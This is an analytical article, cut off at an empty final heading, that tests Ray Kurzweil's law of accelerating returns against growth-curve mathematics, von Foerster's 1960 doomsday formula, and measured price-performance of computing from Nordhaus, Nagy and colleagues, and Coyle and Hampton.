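# The law of accelerating returns, AI winters and the extrapolation of AI progress

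## What the law claims, and the growth curves it relies on

The law of accelerating returns is a theory of technological progress that the American inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil developed in the 1990s. It holds that technology improves exponentially, and at a rising rate, because engineers use each generation of tools to build the next. Kurzweil regards this as a property of evolution in general, with human technology continuing what biological evolution began. He uses the law to make dated forecasts, including one of machines with human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s. The history of artificial intelligence looks less steady, with "AI winters" in which funding and interest fell sharply. Forecasts based on the winters can therefore differ widely from those based on Kurzweil's charts.

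Kurzweil came to the subject through business. The author note to *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) lists text recognition, speech recognition and music synthesisers among his inventions and gives his post as principal researcher at Google. Kurzweil (2005) wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, not because the laboratory can't make them work. So in the 1970s he began to model how fast electronics, memory and communications were improving, so that he could design for the parts that would exist when he finished.

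Kurzweil set out the law in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999): "As order exponentially increases, time exponentially speeds up" (Goodreads, *The Age of Spiritual Machines Quotes*), by which he meant that the gaps between important events shrink. The critic Edward Rothstein found this more startling than any of the book's claims about computers. Rothstein (2000) wrote in *Information Technology Symposium* that the law, if someone could formalise it, would make the pace of change independent of any particular material or invention. He was not convinced that machines would follow the path Kurzweil had outlined.

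Kurzweil (2001) gave the fullest short statement of the law in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He defined order as how well information fits a purpose, added equations for the growth of computing, and argued that the rate of growth should itself rise because people put more money into improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. His 2005 book distinguishes the overall rate of innovation, which he says doubles every decade, from the power of information technologies, which he says doubles about every year. By 2024 he had narrowed his wording, writing that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He also now describes the long-run chart of computing per dollar as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, whereas in 2001 he had stressed that the line curved upwards. This is a substantive difference, and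 explaining why requires some definitions.

### Four growth curves

In exponential growth a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each unit of time, so its doubling time stays constant. In double exponential growth the growth rate rises exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time shrinks so fast that the quantity would reach infinity at a finite date. An S-curve, or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, slows after its midpoint (the inflection point) and levels off at a ceiling.

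The table gives one invented example of each, all starting from 1. On a logarithmic chart, equal vertical distances represent multiplication by the same factor.

| Curve | Step 0 | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Step 10 | On a logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (doubles every step) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | Straight line |
| Double exponential (doublings per step double every two steps) | 1 | 4 | 64 | 16,384 | 1.1 billion | 4.6 billion billion | Bends upwards, never vertical |
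| Hyperbolic (10 divided by the steps left) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 5 | Infinite | Bends upwards, vertical at step 10 |
| S-curve (ceiling of 33) | 1 | 3.7 | 11 | 22 | 29 | 32 | Nearly straight, then bends over to flat |

Two features of the table matter for any forecast. First, the S-curve is at 3.7 and the exponential at 4 at step 2, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide, but by step 10 they differ by a factor of 32. Second, the hyperbolic curve is the slowest of the four for most of the way, even though it is the only one that ends in infinity.

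### A formula that reached infinity in November 2026

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to the human population (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960, *Doomsday*). Most animal populations follow something like an S-curve because crowding slows their growth. The three argued that humans differ because they communicate and form coalitions against nature, so a larger population may grow faster per head than a smaller one. If the growth rate per head is proportional to the population N, then N grows at a rate proportional to N², and the solution of that equation reaches infinity on a definite date.

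They fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 179 billion / τ^0.99

where τ is the number of years left until 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years. The typical miss was about 7 per cent. The decimal works out as Friday 13 November 2026, which was also von Foerster's birthday; the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula tongue-in-cheek. Under it the population always doubles in about half the time that remains. The fit was good enough for von Foerster and colleagues to remark that Napoleon, with the evidence of his day, could have predicted the date to within 30 years.

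The population growth rate peaked at over 2 per cent a year in 1963, three years after they published, and had fallen below 1 per cent by 2020, according to Ortiz-Ospina (2026) in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. The formula requires a rate of about 15 per cent for 2020. For July 2026 it gives a population of some 480 billion, compared with 8.3 billion in StatisticsTimes' *World population*. The predicted day passed, as UA.News noted in *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026), and the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects that the population will peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

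The case is useful because the failure showed so late. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts the point when population began to fall behind the formula at around 1993, while the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, still has it ahead of schedule in 1994. By either account, anyone who watched only the total population would have seen nothing wrong for thirty years after the growth rate peaked. The feedback that von Foerster described was plausible and had fitted two thousand years of data. It stopped because people began to have fewer children, a decision the equation did not include.

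### The five claims

Kurzweil's law also rests on a feedback loop in which more technology speeds up technological progress, but he does not predict that growth will become infinite. The law consists of five claims, and each could be false even if the others are true.

1. Each generation of tools speeds up the making of the next. Kurzweil's example is computer-assisted design, with which engineers use existing computers to develop their successors more quickly.
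2. The price-performance of computing, meaning the calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys, grows exponentially at a rising rate. Kurzweil put the doubling time at three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by 2001.
3. When one paradigm levels off, a new one takes over. A paradigm, in his sense, is a single technical method, such as shrinking transistors, and it follows its own S-curve. He counted at least four such handovers in the history of computing.
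4. Physical limits are too remote to matter this century. He accepted that matter and energy can support only so much computation, and expected this to become an issue within a couple of centuries.
5. Enough computing, with software to match, yields human-level intelligence. He called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and thought the most promising source of the software was the human brain, which researchers would scan and reverse-engineer.

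The usual objection to extrapolating exponential growth is that some resource runs out. Rabbits in Australia, for example, multiplied until they reached the limits of food and space. Kurzweil replied that an evolutionary process draws on its own accumulated order and the variety of its surroundings, which are not scarce in the way food and space are. This may be right about ideas, but the factories, power and money needed to turn ideas into machines may be less plentiful, and the next idea may not arrive before the last one is exhausted.

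Tools that speed up the design of other tools would lower the price of computing, but larger research budgets could lower it too, so a falling price doesn't prove that this feedback exists. It also doesn't show that machines will become intelligent, since computing could keep getting cheaper indefinitely without anyone finding the software that intelligence requires.

The law of accelerating returns is broader than Moore's law, though people often treat the two as the same. On Kurzweil's account, Gordon Moore of Intel observed in the mid-1970s that engineers could fit twice as many transistors on a chip every 24 months. Kurzweil instead tracks calculations per second per dollar, which he plotted for 49 machines going back to the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census. The integrated circuit is the fifth paradigm on his chart, after electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes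 and single transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow it, so its end would not refute him, but a lasting slowdown in calculations per second per dollar would. Kurzweil also disagrees with Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, about what causes Moore's law. Isaac regarded it as a set of expectations and goals within the industry, which firms met because they had planned to, while Kurzweil sees it as one instance of how evolution works.

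Kurzweil derives his forecast of a singularity from the law. By singularity he means a period in which technology changes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life, and he still dates it to around 2045. The word comes from mathematics, where it can describe a quantity that goes to infinity, as in von Foerster's formula, but Kurzweil uses it as a metaphor and insists that rates of change will stay finite. One can also expect a singularity without accepting the law. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and his argument does not depend on any century-long price trend.

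### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted figure is that the 21st century will bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. The premise is that the rate doubles every decade. After t years, then, the rate is 2^(t/10) times what it was in 2000, and adding it up continuously over the century gives

(10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

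The larger number comes from applying the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. The first ten years then count as 20 years of progress, the next ten as 40, and so on up to 10,240, for a total of 20,460. The same shortcut explains why Kurzweil says a century's worth of progress will take only "25 calendar years": 20 years' worth by 2010, another 40 by 2020, and the remaining 40 in five years at eight times the old rate. With continuous growth, it would take about 30 years. The shortcut also explains why he equates the progress of the whole 20th century with "about twenty years" at the 2000 rate, where continuous growth gives 14.4. However, he expected the next two twenty-year amounts of progress to take fourteen years and then seven, which is closer to the continuous answer (12.5 and 6.6) than to the shortcut's ten and five.

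This barely weakens Kurzweil's argument. The shortcut inflates a total by 39 per cent, which "on the order of" allows for, and the ratio between the two centuries is about a thousand by either method. The estimate depends far more on the premise that the rate of progress doubles every ten years. If it doubled every twenty, the century would bring about 900 years of progress.

The claim also changes in the retelling. According to his hosts' summary of *Kurzweil's Law*, a talk in San Francisco, Kurzweil (2005) promised that the next hundred years would bring changes equivalent to the *last* 20,000 years. This is a much weaker claim. If the rate of progress had always doubled every ten years, all past progress would add up to only 14.4 years at the rate of 2000, and the next decade alone would match it. Kurzweil thinks that progress accelerated more slowly in the distant past, which raises that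 sum, but the two claims still differ.

Kurzweil measures the rate of progress by the time between paradigm shifts. His long-run evidence is a set of charts of milestones, from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. He combined fifteen lists by different compilers and found that the milestones fall around a straight line when both the age of an event and the wait for the next one are on logarithmic scales. In his data the wait is very roughly half the age of the event at both ends (two billion years after the origin of life, fourteen years after the personal computer). A wait that shrinks in proportion to age is the hyperbolic pattern again, not exponential growth, and it makes the rate infinite at the date when someone drew up the list. Compilers who remember recent events in finer detail than remote ones would produce the same crowding towards the present. The agreement of fifteen lists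 adds little support, because all the compilers were looking back from about the same year. The ten-year doubling therefore rests on a judgement about which events count. Calculations per second per dollar involve far less judgement of that kind, so they are the fairest test of the law.

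## Kurzweil's formula against the measured price of computing

In a sidebar to his 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote the feedback loop down as equations. V is the price-performance of computing, W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, and t is time. He starts by assuming that computing power is proportional to knowledge:

V = c1 × W

Kurzweil thought this assumption conservative, because independent innovations tend to multiply each other's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better way of wiring the chip improve performance by more than the sum of their separate gains.

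He also assumes that knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, because engineers use computers to design computers. If dW/dt is the rate at which W grows, then

dW/dt = c2 × V

Replacing V with c1 × W, and writing k for c1 × c2, gives dW/dt = kW. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so

W = W0 × e^(kt)

where W0 is the knowledge at the start. The doubling time is 0.69/k and never changes. (Kurzweil's own version starts the stock of knowledge at zero. Taken literally this leaves it at zero for ever, since nobody has any computers to learn with, so W0 has to go in.)

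He called this result a "regular Moore's Law", and it didn't satisfy him, because in his data the doubling time had been falling all century. So he added N, the amount people spend on computing, and let it grow exponentially too, as e^(at). Knowledge now accumulates in proportion to all the computing in use, which is N times V:

dW/dt = k × e^(at) × W

Dividing both sides by W leaves the growth rate of W on the left and k × e^(at) on the right. The growth rate therefore rises exponentially, and integrating from time zero gives

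W = W0 × exp[(k/a)(e^(at) − 1)]

This is a true double exponential, and V has the same form because it is proportional to W.

### The printed solution

The essay gives a different solution, which, with its constants simplified, is V = A × (C^(at))^(bt). Raising a power to a further power multiplies the exponents, so this is C raised to a multiple of t squared. That is not a double exponential, as Kurzweil called it, and it doesn't satisfy his own equation. Its growth rate rises linearly, while the growth rate of a double exponential rises exponentially. If the growth rate doubled between 1950 and 2000, then by 2100 it would be four times its 1950 value on Kurzweil's curve and eight times on a double exponential.

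This was an algebra error, and it doesn't invalidate the idea. The *Singularity is Near Appendix*, from Kurzweil's 2005 book, gives the same equation with a solution that really is a double exponential.

A bigger issue is that the acceleration in Kurzweil's model comes entirely from growth in N, the spending on computers, which he sets as an input. If spending stays constant, a is zero and the model gives only ordinary exponential growth, even with computers helping to design computers. Spending on computers can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

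The "conservative" assumption that V is proportional to W keeps W finite at every date in Kurzweil's model. If innovations multiply, as Kurzweil says they do, and V rises with the square of W, then W grows at a rate proportional to W squared. This is von Foerster's population equation again, and it reaches infinity at a definite date.

### The fit to the twentieth century

Kurzweil then fitted a curve to his chart of historical machines:

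calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00)

This formula is a true double exponential, regardless of the line of algebra above it. For 1900 it gives 10^−5 calculations per second for $1,000, or about one every 28 hours. For 2000 it gives about 2.5 × 10^9, and for 2023 about 1.1 × 10^16. The doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950, 1.2 in 2000 and 0.9 in 2023.

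The most famous date in the essay comes from this curve. Kurzweil put the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023, and the formula gets there late in that year. He added that the estimate of the brain hardly affects the date, and given the formula this is right. If the brain needed a thousand times more, the date would move by only eight or nine years. (The appendix to the 2005 book puts the brain at about 10^16 for a functional simulation, and about 10^19 for one that reproduces the behaviour of every neuron and connection.)

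From 2000 onwards, however, Kurzweil counted "neural net connection calculations", the simple operations that imitate connections between neurons. He took these to be at least 100 times cheaper than calculations on an ordinary processor such as a Pentium. By his reckoning, that difference amounts to about six years of progress. The formula doesn't jump at 2000 to reflect this change in units, so the forecast is harder to disprove: a defender could call it on schedule even if an ordinary processor fell short of it by a factor of 100.

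### Was $1,000 enough for a brain in 2023?

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil says that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did when *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 1.3 years. But his 2001 formula requires growth by a factor of about 220,000 between 2005 and 2023, or one doubling a year, so the growth he now reports is about a twentieth of what he forecast.

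If the formula was exactly right in 2005, multiplying its value for that year by 11,200 gives about 5.5 × 10^14 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023, one thirty-seventh of Kurzweil's figure for the brain. His own chart of the best price-performance achieved up to 2023 also falls short of that figure. Its scale stops at a trillion calculations per second per 2023 dollar, or 10^15 for $1,000, which is a twentieth of the brain figure. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 narrows the gap but does not close it.

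So the date was too early on this reckoning, by about seven years if the 1.3-year doubling continues. Applying the hundredfold discount for neural-net calculations could rescue the date, but would count much of the same gain twice if the best machines of 2023 include chips built for AI. Such chips are already cheap partly because they do simpler, less precise arithmetic.

The miss is modest for a forecast made 22 years ahead, across a range of several million. But its direction matters, because the doubling time was supposed to shrink. Kurzweil's figures put it at 1.3 years after 2005, slightly longer than the 1.2 years his formula gives for 2000. In *celebrating*, a selection of his essays for the fifteenth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2020) still reprinted his earlier statement that the doubling time was now about one year.

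### Two centuries of machines

Kurzweil chose the machines on his chart himself, so a history by someone who wasn't defending a forecast is useful. The Yale economist Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the Dell personal computers of 2006. One unit on his scale is the computing power of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80.

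Nobody ever ran the same task on all these machines, so Nordhaus chained several measures together: addition time for the early calculators, formulas combining speed and memory for the mid-century machines, and sets of real programs for modern computers. Such a chain could drift badly over a trillionfold improvement, so he checked it by having a 1.7 GHz Dell do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person in the direct test, close to the 410 billion given by the chained index. To calculate cost, he spread the price of each machine over its life, assuming 10 per cent interest, 10 per cent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year, and added running costs.

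He found that the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006, and that almost all of the fall came after about 1944. Before 1945 the cost fell by 0.6 per cent a year, which he couldn't distinguish statistically from no fall. He describes a 1946 contest in Tokyo between a champion of the abacus and the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan. The abacus won four of the five events, and at addition it took 75 seconds on average against the calculator's 120.

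Under Kurzweil's formula, $1,000 bought about 6,000 times as much computing in 1940 as in 1900, but Nordhaus's typical cost of computing fell only about sixfold between the late nineteenth century and the 1940s. Nordhaus warns that his early data contain large errors, with estimates for old machines differing by as much as a factor of three, but errors of that size are far too small to explain the gap. The choice of machines probably explains part of it. Kurzweil plotted famous machines, while Nordhaus took the median of the machines he could find for each period, which gives weight to the ordinary adding machines that offices kept buying.

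After the war the formula and the measurements agree much better, and Nordhaus finds slightly more total improvement than the formula gives. But he doesn't find a steady acceleration. The cost of computing fell fast from 1945, then more slowly from the mid-1960s and especially after 1975, a slowdown he could not explain. It fell faster than ever between 1985 and 1995, and a little less fast after that.

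In 2001 Kurzweil cited IBM's projection that its Blue Gene supercomputer would perform a million billion calculations per second by 2005. Nordhaus reports that in November 2006 the Blue Gene/L was the fastest computer in the world, at 28 per cent of that speed. The record was then rising by 87 per cent a year, a rate at which it would reach the target in about two more years.

### Faster than exponential

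The best statistical support for Kurzweil comes from *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), in which Nagy, Farmer and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute tested whether progress had been exponential. They used six series from a database that Koh and Magee had published in 2006. The series cover storage, bandwidth and speed of calculation, each in absolute terms and relative to cost, and five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. From each series, Nagy and colleagues kept only the machines that beat every earlier one.

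They fitted a family of curves with an adjustable shape, ranging from slower-than-exponential growth through exponential to hyperbolic growth. They also allowed for errors that persist from one year to the next, so that a run of good years would not count as many independent pieces of evidence. In all six series, the best fit was faster than exponential, and the difference was statistically significant.

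Kurzweil was therefore right that a straight line on a logarithmic chart doesn't describe the whole period. It is less clear whether his own curve, the double exponential, does. Nagy and colleagues compared four curves using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Two exponentials joined at a kink did best on five of the six series. The double exponential beat the hyperbola on only two and came third overall. The gaps between the top three scores were too small to mean much, so the researchers could rule out only the plain exponential. The curves lie close together over the years with data but diverge widely afterwards, and the researchers warned that a good fit to the past may not predict anything.

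The kinked line fits well, and it has roughly the shape that Nordhaus found, with very little progress before the war and a great deal after it. A single smooth curve drawn through such a record has to bend upwards, so extending it forecasts further acceleration even if the rate has been constant since the kink. Nagy and colleagues didn't interpret their kinks as technological revolutions, and they thought the two-piece curve would forecast poorly because a line that has changed direction once may do so again. That caution seems fair, but it applies to the smooth curves as well. The database they used dates from 2006, so it doesn't cover what happened afterwards.

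### After 2000

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes per second, stopped growing exponentially in 2004. It is a prominent exception to the claim in *The Singularity Is Near* that "every aspect of information and information technology" grows exponentially. Rieber (2014), in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, pointed out that the book's chart of clock speed used an industry projection for the years after 2001, and that actual speeds fell well short of it.

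Growth in memory capacity also slowed, the reverse of an accelerating return. For twenty years, makers of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, had quadrupled chip capacity every three years. From 1998 capacity doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Hard drive prices had fallen exponentially for about thirty years, but they rose after floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. However, calculations per dollar still looked exponential to Rieber in 2014.

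Part of the argument over these trends has been about the meaning of "exponential". When the researcher Ilkka Tuomi denied that computing had improved exponentially, Kurzweil replied by comparing two computers. One was a quarter-MIPS (million instructions per second) machine that he used at MIT in 1967, which cost several million dollars, and the other was a 1,000-MIPS machine that he had recently bought for $2,000. As Rieber notes, Tuomi had denied only that progress was exponential in the strict sense, with a constant doubling time; he hadn't claimed that it was linear. If the MIT machine cost $3 million, Kurzweil's example implies that computing power per dollar doubled about every 1.6 years on average. But an exponential fits any two points, so the comparison can't show whether the growth rate was rising, steady or falling.

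Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*. For central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, they matched prices to scores on four industry benchmarks. For graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and have become the standard chips for AI, they used prices and speeds from the research organisation Epoch AI.

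They give the fall in the cost of GPU computing after 2015 as about 8 per cent a year, but this figure is a base-10 logarithm, and the actual fall is about 17 per cent a year. Nordhaus used natural logarithms, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. The table converts all the rates to doubling times for the computing that a fixed sum of money buys, and compares them with the average that Kurzweil's 2001 formula gives for the same years.

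| Period | Kurzweil's formula (years to double) | Measured (years to double) | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1945 | 3.1 | Over 100 | Nordhaus (his period starts in 1850) |
| 1945–1955 | 2.2 | 1.5 | Nordhaus |
| 1955–1965 | 2.0 | 1.6 | Nordhaus |
| 1965–1975 | 1.7 | 1.9 | Nordhaus |
| 1975–1985 | 1.5 | 3.2 | Nordhaus |
| 1985–1995 | 1.4 | 0.9 | Nordhaus |
| 1995–2006 | 1.2 | 1.1 | Nordhaus |
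| 2000–2005 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Coyle and Hampton, CPUs |
| 2005–2015 | 1.1 | 3.4 | Coyle and Hampton, CPUs |
| 2006–2015 | 1.1 | 2.1 | Coyle and Hampton, GPUs |
| 2015–2022 | 1.0 | 21 | Coyle and Hampton, CPUs |
| 2015–2022 | 1.0 | 3.7 | Coyle and Hampton, GPUs |

Computing kept getting cheaper after 2000, but the doubling time lengthened for both kinds of chip. Under Kurzweil's formula, it should have dropped below a year.

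The 21-year figure overstates the slowdown in CPUs. It averages four benchmarks, and on one of them the cost of computing rose after 2015, which Coyle and Hampton attribute partly to demand for machines that could run AI and partly to the pandemic chip shortages. On the two benchmarks that measure how much work a chip does when running many tasks at once, the doubling time was six to seven years. The GPU figure is also uncertain, with a plausible range of roughly 2.7 to 6 years.

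In Coyle and Hampton's estimates for CPUs, the rate of cost decline more than halved after 2005, although they say in their abstract that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s. Adding GPUs doesn't restore the earlier rate. Even under their most generous assumption, that GPUs grew from 1 per cent of all computing in 2006 to half by 2022, the combined doubling time after 2015 would be 3.6 years.

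Kurzweil's figure of 11,200 implies a doubling every 1.3 years over much the same period. Coyle and Hampton's GPU rates, extended to cover 2005 to 2023, give an improvement of only about 120 times. The results probably differ because Coyle and Hampton followed one kind of chip and one type of arithmetic, at 32-bit precision, while Kurzweil took the best machine of any kind at each date. His figure can therefore include the gain from moving to a new kind of chip and to cheaper arithmetic.

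There is a good case for Kurzweil's approach. People who buy computing for AI care what their money will do, so if shorter numbers are accurate enough, the saving is real. The approach also fits his claim about successive paradigms. But a buyer can switch from general-purpose chips to specialised ones only once, and numbers can only get so short. Once those gains are used up, progress depends on how fast the new chips improve. For the forecast of a brain for $1,000, making up the missing factor of 37 would take about seven years at Kurzweil's rate and about nineteen at the GPU rate.

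## Whether a new technology takes over when an old one levels off

A slower fall in the price of computing would not trouble Kurzweil much if it only meant that one technology was wearing out, because he expects every paradigm to reach the top of its S-curve and a successor to start a new one. His history of computing has five paradigms:

1. Electromechanical calculators, such as the machines behind the US census of 1890.
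2. Relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. His example is Robinson, a British code-breaking machine of the Second World War.
3. Vacuum tubes, which switch a current without moving parts. The television network CBS used a vacuum-tube computer to predict Eisenhower's election in 1952.
4. Transistors, which do the same job in a small piece of solid material. Transistor machines served in the first space launches.
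5. Integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip.

Kurzweil thinks that when engineers see a technology nearing its limit, they look harder for a replacement, which helps bring one about. In a talk from about 2002 on Edge, an online science magazine, he described how engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then transistors were already used in radios and other small niches, and computer makers switched to them.

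To sustain the pace of improvement, each new technology must also arrive soon enough and bring a large enough gain. Suppose each paradigm makes computing a thousand times cheaper in 20 years. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, so computing per dollar doubles every two years on average. If the next paradigm takes 40 years to achieve the same gain, the doubling time rises to four years, even though a new technology did take over. For growth to accelerate, each S-curve must be steeper than the one before, and *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes Kurzweil's cascade this way.

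### The sixth paradigm

Kurzweil chose 2019 as the latest date for the end of Moore's law because by then transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. Chips were flat, while the brain packs its connections into three dimensions, and he thought it obvious that computing would become three-dimensional too. His leading example was the nanotube, a tube of carbon atoms that can serve as a circuit element. By his estimate, nanotube circuits filling one cubic inch would have about a million times the brain's computing power. He also listed three-dimensional silicon chips and optical, crystalline, DNA and quantum computing.

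Whether Moore's law ended depends on whether it is measured by the cost per transistor or the number of transistors. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter critical of Kurzweil, quotes Tsu-Jae King Liu, then dean of engineering at Berkeley and a director of Intel, as saying that the cost per transistor had gone up in the most recent generations, so in that sense the law had stopped. But the number of transistors in the most advanced packages was still doubling about every two years. Kurzweil's date was therefore about right for cost, which matters more to his theory because he tracks how much computing a dollar buys.

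Nanotubes had not succeeded by the time of *Machines of Loving Grace*, which doubted that they would soon. Computing advanced mostly through new arrangements of silicon, starting with the parallel circuits of graphics processors. Specialised AI chips, such as Google's tensor processing units, give up general-purpose functions in favour of the multiplications and additions that neural networks need. Both kinds of chip save circuitry and memory by using numbers of 16, 8 or even 4 bits instead of 32. Manufacturers also stack memory chips and mount the stacks beside the processor, so that data travels a shorter distance.

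The stacked memory is three-dimensional, as Kurzweil predicted. Replying to Theodore Modis's *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he wrote that the sixth paradigm was "now underway" and pointed to stacking in memory and image sensors. Shrinking transistors fits more of them on the same piece of silicon, but a manufacturer that stacks them has to pay for making each added layer. So although stacking saves space and energy, it doesn't by itself make a calculation much cheaper. Liu expects the number of transistors per unit of volume to keep growing, though not exponentially.

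Graphics processors and AI chips make calculations cheaper, but they are integrated circuits, which are Kurzweil's fifth paradigm. His 2001 essay lists parallel processing among the improvements in computer design that engineers add on top of better chips, so by his own classification it belongs to that paradigm too. He also expected cheap, brain-like arithmetic to dominate, and for AI it now does, so that forecast has held up better than the one about nanotubes. He was right that engineers would find other ways to continue the progress, and partly right about the third dimension, but no new kind of device has taken over the calculating.

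### Are four handovers enough?

Five paradigms make only four handovers, which is a small sample for a law. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough estimate of the chance of another. If something has happened n times out of n, and one began with no idea how likely it was, the chance that it happens again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After four handovers, a fifth is likely but far from certain, with a chance of 5/6, and the chance of three more in a row is 5/8.

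The number of handovers is debatable, because a relay is an electromechanical device and an integrated circuit consists of transistors. Merging each pair would leave only two handovers and lower the chance of another to 3/4.

Timing is a greater difficulty for Kurzweil, because on his theory paradigm shifts should come faster and faster. He dates integrated circuits to around 1958, 68 years after the census of 1890, and the four earlier paradigms fit into that interval. The integrated circuit has now lasted another 68 years by itself. By his own formula, the computing that $1,000 buys rose about 1.6-million-fold from 1900 to 1958 and about 160-million-fold from 1958 to 2000. Most of that later growth came within this one paradigm, so it isn't evidence that a new technology arrives when an old one levels off.

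People could once reliably travel no faster than a horse, about 35 miles per hour. Steam trains matched that by 1830, and cars, aeroplanes and rockets followed, as *Machines of Loving Grace* recounts. Travel too had five paradigms and four handovers, so in 1969 Laplace's rule would have given the same 5/6 probability of a sixth. On 26 May of that year, the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour on their way back from the Moon, a record that stood for more than half a century.

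The transistor's early use in radios suggests that people can sometimes recognise the next paradigm in advance, but only hindsight separates it from the candidates that stayed in their niches. Kurzweil named six candidates in 2001, and none has yet displaced the ordinary silicon chip. Quantum computers, for instance, promise enormous gains on a few special tasks rather than faster computing in general. If any technique that keeps the curve rising counts as the new paradigm, the claim that a new paradigm will take over can't be proved wrong. To make it testable, a forecaster would have to name the device and a date by which it will do most of the world's computing.

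### Airliners and clock speeds

A new technology can work well and still not take over from one that has levelled off. Jet airliners cruised at around 900 kilometres per hour by the early 1960s, and they still do. Concorde carried passengers at about twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it was expensive to run, and no supersonic airliner has entered service since it retired.

In Edge's *One Half an Argument* (2001), Kurzweil wrote that only the processing and movement of information grows exponentially. He argued that transport had levelled off because communication increasingly met needs that used to require a journey, leaving little pressure to find a new paradigm. Video calls do replace some trips, but it is hard to believe that demand for travel had disappeared when the number of air passengers rose more than tenfold between 1970 and 2019, and cost seems a better explanation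 for the levelling off.

Clock speed is a harder case for him, because it belongs to information technology. The fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.8 billion cycles per second. Twenty years later the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 billion, in short bursts. Doubling every two years would have taken them to almost 4,000 billion. Chipmakers could not raise the speed much further without overheating the chip, and no other technology has restarted the trend.

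A defender can reply that clock speed was the wrong measure, because people care about how much work a computer gets done, not how many cycles it takes. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion, *review of kurzweil the singularity is near*, points out that newer processors outperform the Pentium 4 by about as much as Moore's law would suggest, even when they run at half the clock speed. They do more in each cycle and have several cores.

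Whether this defence succeeds depends on the computing task. If a share s of a job has to run in sequence, extra processors can speed up the whole job by a factor of at most 1/s, a result known as Amdahl's law. With 5 per cent in sequence, even a million processors can't make the job more than 20 times faster. Tasks of that sort needed faster clock speeds, and no full substitute arrived. Neural network training can be split across processors unusually well, so the defence is much stronger for AI.

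A forecaster who charts many quantities and drops the ones that level off will always be left with exponentials, so it matters when a defender of accelerating returns chose the measure. In 2001, before clock speeds stalled, Kurzweil named calculations per second per dollar as the most appropriate measure, so he can't have chosen it because of the stall. However, his 2005 book included clock speed among the exponential trends.

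### Lanier's charge

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, had raised this suspicion in *Postscript Re* (2001), where he asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck" by choosing points that fitted the curves he wanted. He wrote that a pessimist could plot Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the recent failures on Mars, and conclude that space exploration was winding down for good. Lanier didn't believe that extrapolation, but he thought Kurzweil's method was essentially the same.

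Kurzweil replied that adding points only made the trends clearer, and asked whether Lanier really imagined that some calculating device of 1901 had better price-performance than those of 2001. None did, but this shows only that computing improved a great deal. Lanier had asked about the shape of the curve, which does depend on the choice of machines, as Nordhaus's pre-war figures show. It also depends on the starting date. *Machines of Loving Grace* objects that the chain leaves out the abacus, the ancient Greek Antikythera mechanism and Charles Babbage's analytical engine. With those included, the history of calculation begins with a very long period in which successors were rare.

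Lanier's dinosaur example is a better argument than his example of space missions. Many dinosaurs grew larger in a kind of arms race, and extrapolating that trend might have led to a forecast of descendants as big as the universe. That race stopped, and evolution went on to races over other things. On this view, progress can continue indefinitely while any particular quantity levels off. Kurzweil explains transport in the same way, with communication taking over from travel. But if progress can shift like this, it could also shift from calculations per dollar to something else, and a forecast of calculations per dollar would then fail.

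### Modis and the larger S-curve

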